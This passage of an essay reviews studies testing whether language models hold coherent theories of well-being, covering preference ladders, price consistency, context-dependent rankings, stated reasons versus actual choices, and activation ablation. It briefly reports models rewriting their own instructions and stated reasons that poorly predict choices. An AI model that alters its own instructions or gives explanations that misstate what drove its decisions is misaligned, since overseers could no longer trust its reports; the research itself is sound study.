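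Ajavi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, so the gap between personal freedom on one side and life and species on the other must have another source. But noise may not affect the subjects equally, because it causes more reversals where the steps are small or the win rates are close to 50%, and the subjects may differ in both respects. The researchers acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighboring steps.

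Flat curves can also make a model look more coherent than it is. If a model rejects all seven versions of an outcome every time, its curve is seven zeros, which counts as monotone because it never falls. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was notably flat. With reasoning on, 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had a much lower share of monotone curves, but 86.1% of its curves showed such a trend. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from ignoring improvements. This may be a particular problem for well-being. In three cases the researchers couldn't score the regression because the model had made the same choice throughout the test data, and all three involved well-being ladders.

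Finally, a falling win rate can be consistent with a utility function. In the Thurstonian model, suppose B's utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and A's has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The language model then picks A over B 84% of the time. Suppose the improved version, A+, has a higher mean of 1.2 but a standard deviation of 1.9, perhaps because its description is harder to interpret. The language model picks A+ over B only 73% of the time. It still usually prefers both versions to B, and a single utility function describes all of its choices.

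This can't happen if the win rate drops from above 50% to below it. In that case the model usually prefers A to B but B to A+, and if it also prefers A+ to A, its preferences form a real cycle. Ajavi and colleagues do not report how often the curves cross 50% in this way, which would be more informative than how often they dip. Their results are good evidence that fitted utilities miss local irregularities in models' choices, but weaker evidence that models have no stable ranking.

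### Amounts of money and moral arguments

A model could rank options in a stable order and still be inconsistent about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this using prices in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a user's description of his or her priorities and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In others, they presented two items with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

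A model's estimates of what two options are worth to a user should agree with its answer when asked to compare them directly. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $500 for flight A, which costs $400, and up to $440 for flight B, which costs $300. The user would gain $100 from A and $140 from B, so the price of B could rise by $40 before the two were equally attractive. If the model answers $90 when asked directly how much the price of B could rise, its answers differ by $50.

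Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each and searched for the dollar values that best fitted each model's average answers. Repeating the questions let them separate persistent disagreement from random variation, which averages out. For five of the models, no single set of values fitted in any of the nine combinations of subject and user. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the test rejected a single set of values in four of the nine. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

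The two ways of asking mostly disagreed about how much better one option was, rather than which option was better. Their answers differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favored opposite options in only 2% to 13%. Ford and colleagues also compared a model's direct answer about two offers with the sum of its answers along a chain of intermediate offers. The two differed significantly in 6% to 69% of cases, but clear reversals were rare.

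These results depend on the assumption that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, whatever the user's budget. A model that considered a tight budget might fail the test for a sensible reason. Ford and colleagues also note that people are inconsistent about what they would pay, and nobody has yet run the same test on people. Even so, the results bear on preference theories, because a model that followed one would need stable estimates of how much people want things, and these models' estimates depended on how the researchers asked.

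The six models included Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, which are more recent than those in the ladder experiment. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better or worse.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78% in models' moral reasoning. This is the most striking figure in this literature, but also the weakest evidence. The researchers wrote four scenarios and asked about each in the language of three moral traditions (duties, consequences and virtues), with three versions of each prompt. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They then translated the answers into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini and human annotators, and looked for contradictions between answers to different versions of the same prompt.

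The 78% figure comes from seven out of nine pairs of answers, all about one scenario and one tradition. In that scenario, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the grocery store. Across all scenarios and traditions, the individual results add up to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

The versions of the prompt also differed in more than wording. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another described telling the truth as rigid rule-following that harms a vulnerable person. Both asked whether the choice described was morally correct. A model that answered "no" to both might be inconsistent, or its answers might reflect the view that each choice wrongs the mother in some way. Some of the contradictions are also doubtful. Nokhiz and colleagues count two of Llama's answers as conflicting because one made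 the morality of the choice depend on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, but many people would accept both. The experiment shows that small models' moral explanations shift with the framing of a question, but it provides little evidence on whether their verdicts on well-being are coherent.

### How much incoherence rules out a theory

A model that follows one theory but misjudges how much good each life contains should make most of its mistakes between lives that are nearly equal by that theory's measure. Suppose one life contains more good than another by an amount Δ, and the model's estimate of each life is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. The model will then pick the worse life with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), which is 24% when Δ equals σ, 8% when Δ is twice σ, and 2% when Δ is three times σ. Ford and colleagues cite studies that found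 this pattern in people.

The percentage of reversals alone can't show whether a model follows a theory. In the ladder experiment, about 40% of curves contained a reversal. Each curve has six steps, so if the reversals were independent and spread evenly, they would affect only about 8% of steps. That 8% could come from a model that misranks outcomes that are nearly equal or from one that occasionally misranks outcomes that are far apart. Only the first looks like a model that follows a theory with some noise.

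A cycle of preferences among very different lives would be strong evidence that a model follows none of the theories, if it persisted when the tester reworded the descriptions and swapped the order of the options. No theory that gives each life a single overall score could produce such a cycle, whichever goods it counted. None of these studies reports one for judgments about well-being. Their results are consistent with models ranking very different outcomes reliably, ranking similar outcomes unreliably, and judging the amounts involved inconsistently. A model that followed any of the three theories with errors could produce these results.

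The unstable amounts limit how precisely anyone could describe such a theory. Suppose a model's estimate of how much better one option is changes by a fifth when the question changes form. Then a claim that the model counts friendship 1.3 times as heavily as pleasure means little unless that ratio holds across several ways of asking.

Ladders could be more useful if testers built them around cases where the theories disagree. All three predict a rising curve for a ladder in which a friendship deepens. A better ladder would take the man who wants to copy out the telephone directory and strengthen his desire in seven steps, while keeping his enjoyment and the usefulness of the copy fixed. At each step, the tester would ask the model whether the copying or a pleasant evening would be better for him. A preference theory predicts that the copying will win more often as the desire grows. Hedonism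 predicts a flat curve, so a clear and steady rise would count against it, but small dips would not. The tester would have to keep the setting the same throughout, because a model's priorities can also change with its task.

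## How a model's priorities change with context

Suppose the woman who wants to write the history of her town's shipyard asks a model about it twice, a week apart, and gets different answers. Both answers may still reflect the same view of what is good for her, because the conversations can differ in other ways.

When a model gives her different answers about the book on two occasions, it has changed theories only if its standard of what is good for her has changed. The facts may differ instead. If she mentions the second time that her doctor wants her to sleep more, six years of night work look worse on all three theories. The question may also differ, since a model can write her a speech to persuade her husband that she should do the book without judging that it would be good for her. But if the facts and the question stay the same, the standard may have changed, for example from achievement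 to enjoyment. While drafting a newspaper profile of her, the model answers that the book would improve her life because it would be a real achievement. While comforting her after a bad night, it answers that the book would make her life worse because she wouldn't enjoy writing it.

The standard can also change by degrees. A model might count both achievement and enjoyment in every conversation but weight them differently from one conversation to another. To detect either kind of change, a tester has to vary the context while keeping the facts and the question fixed, which is difficult.

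### The same choices in different writing tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices between two options as part of different writing tasks. At the top of the prompt, they told the model that it was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. After the options, they told it to reason within that task before choosing. A neutral prompt contained only the question. The researchers did not tell the models to play a character, because earlier studies had shown that doing so changes the values they express. They collected more than 1.2 million choices.

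In one experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes included preventing one death in a particular region of the world, owing $10,000, saving 100 elephants and stopping an AI system from being shut down. The researchers then fitted a separate utility function for each model in each context.

The broad ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between contexts, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.96. However, on average across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of contexts.

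That figure overstates how unstable the rankings were. Five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change, and only 21.9% of the comparisons were significant. If those changes had been scattered at random, about 92% of outcomes would have had at least one, so the changes were concentrated in certain outcomes. Outcomes about animals and human lives moved by about three places on average, and world events such as nuclear war by 1.4. Fourteen of the 50 outcomes were a death prevented or a year of life added in one of seven regions. Models probably value these about equally, so a slight shift in utility could move one of them past several others.

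| Model | Average change in rank | Comparisons with a significant change | Outcomes that changed at least once | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 places | 12.0% | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 places | 17.4% | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.0 places | 29.4% | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2.9 places | 17.6% | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 places | 33.0% | 70% | 3.68× |

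Outcomes moved about as far in the small Llama model's rankings as in Claude's, although Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most sensitive to context and the small Llama as the least. Fewer of the Llama model's changes were statistically significant, probably because its answers were noisier, which makes real changes harder to detect. The exchange rates in the last column are better evidence that Claude is more sensitive.

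An exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities. If preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 1.5, the death counts for twice as much. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers calculated this ratio in all five contexts and divided the largest by the smallest:

shift(A, B) = max_c |μ_A(c)/μ_B(c)| ÷ min_c |μ_A(c)/μ_B(c)|

Here μ_A(c) is the utility of outcome A in context *c*. The median shift, averaged over the models, was 2.47.

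Two features of this measure inflate it. First, random error alone will make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. With random errors of 10% in each ratio, the typical shift would be about 1.25 even if context had no effect. Second, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, so ratios become unstable for outcomes with utilities near zero. If B's utility falls from 0.10 to 0.04 while A's stays at 1, the exchange rate rises from 10 to 25, although B's utility has changed by only 0.06. The comparison with large sums of money is probably more reliable, because the utility of a million dollars is unlikely to be near zero. The value of a human life still varied by a factor of 1.89 at the median on that comparison.

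### Why the shifts are not random

Trhlik and colleagues call the shifts "structured, not stochastic" because several of them followed a pattern, whereas random variation would push each model in its own direction. In a second experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which had better vibes or a more interesting culture, and on two factual traits, democracy and life expectancy. All five models ranked countries of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) higher than usual when writing a vlog and lower than usual under the neutral prompt.

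Context also had a larger effect than chance or rewording. When the researchers tested this on Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing the question in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%. They counted a difference as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the temperature result is about what chance alone would give.

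In the utility experiment, Reddit posts were the most unusual context. Rankings differed 39% more in comparisons that involved Reddit than in the others. The neutral prompt was the second most unusual. It differed from the four writing tasks by 2.7 places on average, while the tasks differed from one another by 2.4. An average of the four tasks would have differed from them by less than 2.4. Reasoning under the neutral prompt was also distinctively formal and essay-like, with more hedging than in any other context. A tester who removes the context to find a model's "real" priorities is therefore measuring its priorities in one more context. This applies to the earlier work on utility functions, which used prompts of this kind.

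The country experiment also gives a reason to doubt that all these shifts are changes in values. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether someone is writing a school essay or a vlog, yet the models' answers to the two factual questions changed significantly in 31% of comparisons, against 40% for matters of taste. Claude's answers changed more often on factual questions, in 14 of 20 comparisons, than on matters of taste, in 19 of 40. The factual changes were small. The gap between the rankings of the Global North and South moved by 0.4 places on factual questions and 1.9 on matters of taste. Still, they show that a writing task can change a model's answers without changing any standard of what is good.

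As with *Utility Engineering*, none of the questions compared theories of well-being.

### Abstract values and concrete conflicts

People often endorse a value in general and then give it up in a particular case. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, do the same in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values. First they gave the models a standard questionnaire of 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities. Then they gave them 36 scenarios from public, professional and personal life in which opposing values conflicted. In one, a government proposed total surveillance of data to prevent terrorism, which set security against independence. GPT-4o scored how well each answer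 fitted the relevant value on a scale from 1 to 6.

In the concrete conflicts, tradition and benevolence (care for people close to you) gained importance in all ten models, by 0.78 and 0.64 points on average. Independent thought and action gained 0.65 points on average and rose in eight models. Conformity lost 0.99 points and power lost 0.38, and both fell in nine models. Universalism (concern for all people and nature) lost 0.53 points and fell in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from broad ideals to pragmatic priorities.

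A model could show this pattern without changing its standard. The questionnaire never requires giving up one value for another, whereas the scenarios do, and they include facts about how much of each is at stake. Someone who thinks equality generally matters more than family can consistently help her brother when doing so reduces equality only slightly. Because the questionnaire and the scenarios differ in both the facts and the question, comparing them can't isolate a change in the standard.

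Hedonism, as one of Schwartz's ten values, means wanting pleasure for oneself, which is different from hedonism as a theory of well-being. When the researchers told the models that delay would cause a disaster and that they must choose at once, this value fell and security rose in all ten models. A philosophical hedonist could make the same choices, because disasters cause a great deal of pain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each scenario with a neutral prompt, a prompt that gave the model the role of someone who favors a value, such as a security official, and one that gave it the role of an opponent, such as a civil-rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest in the supporter's role, lower under the neutral prompt and lowest in the opponent's role. The average gap between the two roles was 2.46 points. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and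 Qwen3-Max to act as a person governed by a single principle. The chosen value became the top priority every time, even when it had previously ranked last.

These large shifts mostly reflect changes in the question. The prompt called for a security official's case, and a debater who argues for surveillance need not have changed her mind about it. When the researchers invited criticism of independence and universalism, all ten models still expressed neutral or favorable views of them on average. When they invited praise of power and conformity, the average view remained slightly negative. This suggests that some evaluations persist even when the prompt encourages the opposite view, although the training that makes a model polite could also make it reluctant to praise power.

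### A preference that held across dilemmas

*Growth First, Care Second* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a more stable pattern. The researchers took 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit forums about careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option, then grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones: growth, security, achievement and connection. Finally, they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between the options.

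To score a value, Chen and colleagues calculated how often the models chose it over each of the other three and averaged the results. If *R*_ij is the share of conflicts between values *i* and *j* in which a model chose *i*, the overall score of *i* is

*R*_i = (*R*_ij + *R*_ik + *R*_il) / 3

The scoring method prevents a value from scoring well merely because it was often compared with values the model rarely favors. Growth scored above connection by 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini. It scored higher in every forum for every model, and the difference was statistically significant in all 12 cases except DeepSeek on men's advice, where the dataset was smallest.

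The size of the preference varied much more than its direction. It ranged from 6.9 points for GPT-4o on women's advice to 34.5 points for DeepSeek on friendship. All three models favored security more, and growth less, in the women's forum than in the careers forum. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found that the broad order of outcomes held across contexts while the amounts varied.

But Trhlik and colleagues changed only the writing task, while Chen and colleagues changed only the options, since people who post about careers have different problems from people who post about friends. A model with a fixed standard could favor security more in the women's forum because more of those posts describe a threat, so the variation between forums is weak evidence that the standard changed. The consistent preference for growth isn't strong evidence of a fixed standard either, because nobody tested whether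 it would persist if the writing task changed.

It also doesn't favor any of the three theories. An objective-list theorist may value personal development in itself, a hedonist may expect it to bring pleasure, and a preference theorist may think that people who ask about quitting their jobs usually want to quit. It is also unclear whether the models were judging what was good for the person asking. The "connection" category includes caring for others, so an option in it might be worse for the user and better for her friend. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified by assigning each option only one value, although real choices usually involve several.

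### Varied training text and changing characters

One proposed cause is the variety of models' training text. Reddit users differ from the general population in their values, and both differ from journalists and people who write school essays. By learning to predict all this text, a model learns to associate different views with different kinds of writing. Trhlik and colleagues argue that later training, which teaches the model to be a helpful assistant, mainly changes its style and leaves these associations in place. They point out that context affected models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture.

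This is suggestive, but all five models had gone through some form of assistant training, which could have taught them to adapt to the task. A better test would compare each model with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. If the Reddit prompt produced the same shifts in both versions, the assistant training could not have caused them.

A related explanation is that a language model takes on different characters. To continue a text well, a model has to write as its author would, and an author has values as well as a style. The vlog prompt might lead it to write as a cheerful young traveler and the neutral prompt as a careful essayist. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar idea with an analogy from quantum physics, in which the model holds many possible priorities in "superposition" until a context makes one set visible. The analogy doesn't explain how the context does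 this, and they say their evidence concerns only behavior.

The two explanations are compatible, since a model would learn the characters from varied text. If the writing task affects a model's choices by suggesting an author, most of the shifts should disappear when every prompt describes the same author. For example, each prompt could describe a retired nurse of 70 who is writing a news article, a vlog script or a school essay for an evening class. If the shifts remain, the type of text is affecting the choices in some other way. Zhang and colleagues' results show that models can adopt characters when told to, but not that a model does so whenever it writes a vlog.

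A model might also have the same priorities throughout and choose whatever it expects the user to want in a Reddit post. It would then be answering "which would suit this post?" rather than "which is better?" Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's guess about what the user expects.

### Contextualism about well-being

Some philosophers think that a change of standard can be correct, although so far it has looked like a defect. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Anna Alexandrova argues that what we mean by "well-being" depends on who is asking and why. A development economist, a doctor and a close friend use different standards, and none of them is necessarily mistaken. This view is called contextualism, and Alexandrova first defended it in *Doing Well in the Circumstances* (2013).

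In her main example, three people ask a pregnant woman called Masha how she is doing. A stranger who sees her fall on the ice wants to know whether she is in pain and can get home. A friend wants to know whether she is depressed and whether her hopes are working out. A social worker checks whether she has enough money and people to rely on. The stranger and the social worker can correctly conclude that Masha is doing well, while the friend can correctly conclude that she isn't, even though nothing in her life has changed between the conversations.

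Alexandrova concludes from this that both which goods count toward Masha's well-being and how much of them she needs to count as doing well depend on the context. She thinks the three general theories are too abstract to guide the people who measure well-being. For example, nobody can work out from hedonism alone whether a quality-of-life questionnaire suits people with diabetes. She therefore wants more specific, "mid-level" theories. According to a review of her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these apply to particular kinds of people, such as toddlers, in particular circumstances.

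Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, accepts only the first conclusion. He argues that context changes the threshold for "doing well" but not what makes a life go well. He compares "doing well" with "tall". A boy can be tall for his class and short for a basketball player, but his height doesn't depend on the conversation. Similarly, someone recovering from a serious accident can be "doing really well" for a patient, although her life is going worse than usual.

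Fletcher offers another explanation for the different goods. The social worker checks Masha's money and support because they usually lead to a good life, not because she thinks a good life consists of them. She would presumably agree that somebody with money and family could still be living badly. Other people ask about one aspect of well-being, such as how Masha feels, without implying that it is the only one. Fletcher's explanation seems better for the social worker, since hardly anyone regards a bank balance as good in itself. It is less decisive for specialists who spend their careers measuring one thing and call it well-being, because, as he allows, they may be using the word in a technical sense.

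In *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018), Eden Lin opposes a different kind of variation, arguing that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that can be well or badly off. He applies the idea to infants in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*. Some theories require a person to have fairly advanced mental abilities, such as being able to judge her life as a whole. Because things can go well or badly for a newborn, who can't do this, Lin concludes that such theories are false of newborns and that we should think they are false of adults too.

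Invariabilism still allows different advice for different people. Suppose a theory counts both pleasure and achievement as good for everybody. A newborn can't achieve anything, so only her pleasure will matter in practice. For her mother, a model that follows the theory will also consider her career. Lin rules out separate theories for the newborn and her mother. His claim is about differences between people, not between uses of the term, so he could accept that doctors and friends use "doing well" in different senses. He would conflict with Alexandrova where her mid-level theories imply that toddlers and adults have fundamentally different kinds of well-being.

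In *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, Gavran Miloš (2026) rejects Alexandrova's pluralism in favor of a theory based on capabilities, the things a person is really able to do and be.

### Which shifts contextualism could excuse

If Fletcher is right that only the threshold moves, context can change whether somebody counts as doing well but cannot reverse a comparison, just as the taller of two boys remains taller whichever team they try out for. A model could be following one theory if it told Masha's friend that Masha was doing badly and told a stranger that she was doing well. But a moving threshold could not explain why a model judged Masha better off with the baby than without it in one context, and worse off in another. Explaining that reversal would require Alexandrova's stronger claim that different goods count in different contexts.

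Even on that claim, the goods have to fit the purpose of the assessment. If models still favored security in personal advice and growth in careers advice when the dilemmas were matched, a contextualist could defend them because a friend and a careers adviser have different roles. She could also defend a model that gave more weight to comfort when advising a nurse than when helping someone plan the next ten years. These defenses would show that a model can follow several theories without making a mistake if it applies each one consistently in its own context, but not that it follows a single theory.

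Contextualism gives much less support to the shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other contexts. A school essay has no special purpose that makes a human life matter less. Writing for Reddit is also no reason to value a life in one region more relative to a life in another. No theory of well-being can justify a change in the model's answer about which country has the higher life expectancy.

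A tester could check whether contextualism explains a shift in a model's answers by stating the standard in the question. For example, the tester might first ask only whether the old poet whose daughter writes his fan letters is "better off" with them, once while the model is helping a doctor who is worried about his mood and once while it is helping a friend who is writing his biography. The model might answer yes to the doctor and no to the friend, and a contextualist could accept both answers. The tester then asks again in both conversations, specifying that "better off" covers everything that is good for him in itself over his whole life, whatever the doctor or the friend needs to know. If the two answers now agree, the original difference came from what "better off" meant. If they still disagree, the model is applying different standards to the same question, which contextualism doesn't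 justify.

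## What a model's stated reasons and internal representations show

Suppose a model answers yes when a doctor asks whether the old poet is better off with his daughter's letters, and no when a biographer asks. The tester can ask the model why, but its explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. If it does, an answer such as "because the letters give him pleasure" could identify the theory behind a verdict that would otherwise fit several. Researchers have compared models' stated reasons with their choices in moral and practical dilemmas, but not in judgments about well-being.

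### Reasons before and after a choice

The reasons models give depend partly on whether they give them before or after choosing. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. In one condition, models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they chose first and then explained their choice.

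Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as saving the most lives or the most years of life, and eight were deontological, appealing to duties or rules such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers scored each response by subtracting the deontological share of its reasons from the consequentialist share, so a response with three consequentialist reasons and two deontological ones would score 0.2.

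About 53% of the reasons models gave before choosing appealed to outcomes, compared with about 62% of the reasons they gave after choosing (average scores of 0.052 and 0.230). The reasoning before a choice was therefore slightly consequentialist on average, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological.

Models also saved the larger group more often when they reasoned before choosing, even though they appealed less to outcomes in that condition. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.792 when they reasoned first and 0.641 when they chose first. One explanation is that the labels are a poor guide to which choice a reason supports. Treating everyone equally counted as deontological, but models that gave this reason more often also saved the larger group more often.

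Across models, reasons given before a choice were more closely related to it than reasons given afterward. Testers should therefore ask for reasons first, although asking may itself change the choice.

None of these reasons would distinguish the three theories of well-being. If a model's reason for saving a child is that she has more years ahead of her, those years could matter for their pleasures, for the desires she will satisfy or for the friendships she will have. Hedonists, preference theorists and objective-list theorists can all be consequentialists, because consequentialism is about which actions are right and doesn't specify what is good for people.

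### Whether models act on the reasons they state

A tester could ask a model for its general view and then check whether it follows that view in specific cases. Gu, Wang and Han did this in *Alignment Revisited* (2025) with 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and sacrificing lives. They asked models each question in ten paraphrases and then gave them related scenarios. If a model endorsed a principle in 80% of the paraphrases and followed it in 43% of the scenarios, its deviation would be 0.37. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

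The general questions in Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire did not always match their scenarios. One question was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model played Peter and had to say which of two women he liked. A model could consistently think that most people put money first and that Peter doesn't. Another question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of its scenarios involved sacrificing two. For well-being, "Is pleasure the only thing that is good for a person in itself?" would be a fair question to compare with the poet's case, but "Does happiness matter most?" would be too vague.

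*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used a more careful design. It asked four small or medium-sized models, each with and without extended reasoning, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For a drug, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

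The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others:

logit Pr(A chosen) = β₀ + Σ β_f *d_f*

Here *d_f* is the number of levels by which option A exceeds option B on attribute *f*, and β_f is that attribute's weight. Each attribute contributes β_f × *d_f* to the choice. Suppose A is one level better on efficacy, with a weight of 1.5, and two levels better on durability, with a weight of 0.5. B is one level better on safety, with a weight of 0.8. The contributions are 1.5, 1.0 and −0.8, which sum to 1.7, so the regression predicts A, and efficacy contributes most.

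The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute that a model named matched the main driver only 61.0% of the time. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers identified the driver of the choice that the regression predicted, and in about 20% of cases the model chose the other option. A model that named a good reason for its actual choice would then count as wrong. When Freedman and Toni instead identified the driver of the actual choice, models named a different attribute in 42.0% of the cases where the top two contributions were closest in size and 11.0% of those where they were furthest apart.

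The best evidence comes from 314 cases in which the model named one attribute and the regression identified another, even after allowing for the model's actual choice. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. So when the two disagreed, past choices were the better guide to what mattered. The stated reasons were not arbitrary, however. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named the irrelevant attribute less than 1% of the time.

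A tester could use the same design for well-being by describing pairs of lives in terms of enjoyment, satisfied desires and friendship. If a model gave friendship as its reason but changed its verdict only when the tester removed enjoyment, its stated reason would be a poor guide to its theory.

Even an accurate reason may be ambiguous. In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own instructions to make themselves happier. Claude models emphasized intellectual goods such as curiosity and honesty, while GPT-4o and Grok-4 emphasized contentment and playfulness. The experiment concerned the models' own happiness, had only three runs per model, and used a language model to label the themes, so it provides little evidence about how models judge people's lives. But the differences are a reason to ask what a model means when it explains that someone would be "happier".

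### Finding a direction and removing it

Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to rely on its explanations. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some features of the text correspond roughly to directions in that space. For example, descriptions of more pleasant evenings might lie further along one direction.

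The simplest way to find such a direction is to collect the activations for many pleasant and many unpleasant descriptions, average each group and subtract:

*v* = mean(pleasant) − mean(unpleasant)

Dividing *v* by its length gives a direction of length 1, written *v̂*. The researcher then tests it on new descriptions. The projection of an activation *h* onto the direction is a single score, *s* = *h* · *v̂*, which should be higher for more pleasant descriptions. If it is, the researcher can remove, or "ablate", the direction while the model answers a question:

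*h*′ = *h* − *s* *v̂*

In a simplified example, each of a model's activations has only two numbers. The average activation is (4, 3) for pleasant descriptions and (1, −1) for unpleasant ones. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v̂* is (0.6, 0.8). A new description with activation (4, 2) has a score of 4.0, close to the pleasant average of 4.8 and far from the unpleasant average of −0.2. Ablation changes the activation to (1.6, −1.2), whose score is 0.

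A score of 0 is not necessarily neutral, though. In this example it is almost the same as the average score for unpleasant descriptions, so ablation would make the evening look unpleasant instead of hiding how pleasant it was. Setting the score to 2.3, halfway between the pleasant and unpleasant averages, would hide this better.

### When one kind of good affects another

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used this method to study whether models confuse different kinds of goodness. They took 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (*r* = .05). In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the correlation was .46.

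The model's moral ratings barely changed with grammar, but the morality of the action affected how it rated grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence contains no errors. The researchers also added an irrelevant object to each sentence, such as a watch on the nurse's wrist during the kidney donation, and asked the model how valuable the object was. Qwen's answers depended more on the morality of the action than on the object's price.

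Cho and colleagues found a morality direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 harmful actions from the average for 48 virtuous ones. Scores along this direction correlated with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios. The morality and grammar scores of the 68 test sentences correlated at .75 in the layer where they overlapped most. The model's internal activity therefore mixed morality with grammar, as its ratings did.

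The researchers then altered the morality direction while the model rated grammar. At some middle layers, this brought its ratings closer to people's. The same change raised the correlation between its price estimates and actual prices from .20 to .55 at the best layer. This is evidence that moral information had interfered with both judgments, although the effect varied between layers and the best of many layers will look good partly by chance.

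Ordinary ablation had given unreliable results, so the researchers subtracted twice the score, which reverses the direction instead of setting it to zero. If all of morality's influence on grammar ratings had passed through this direction, reversing it would have turned a bonus for good deeds into an equal penalty, and the ratings would have been no more accurate. The ratings did become more accurate, which suggests that only part of the influence passed through the direction and that reversing this part canceled some of the rest.

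Similar confusion could distort verdicts about well-being. A swindler might enjoy a long life, get everything he wants and have loyal friends. If a model rates his life as worse for him than an honest man's, it may be counting virtue as good for a person, as Fletcher's list does, or it may be rating everything connected with a swindler lower. A tester could ask the model to estimate the price of each man's watch. If it also gives the swindler's watch a lower price, its lower rating of his life is weak evidence that it counts virtue as part of well-being.

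### Separating two moral theories inside a model

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) tried to separate two whole theories, deontology and utilitarianism (the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being). They studied three older models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They first looked for attention heads, the components that move information between words, whose activity predicted the answers to questions about both theories. Then they found units in the next part of each layer that were aligned with the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology". To push a model toward one theory, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units associated only with the other theory.

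They tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each response began "From a", and they compared the probabilities of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" as the next word. The table shows the average share for utilitarianism.

| Model | No intervention | Pushed toward utilitarianism | Pushed toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
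| Yi 1.5 6B | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended, but pushing Vicuna toward utilitarianism made it less utilitarian.

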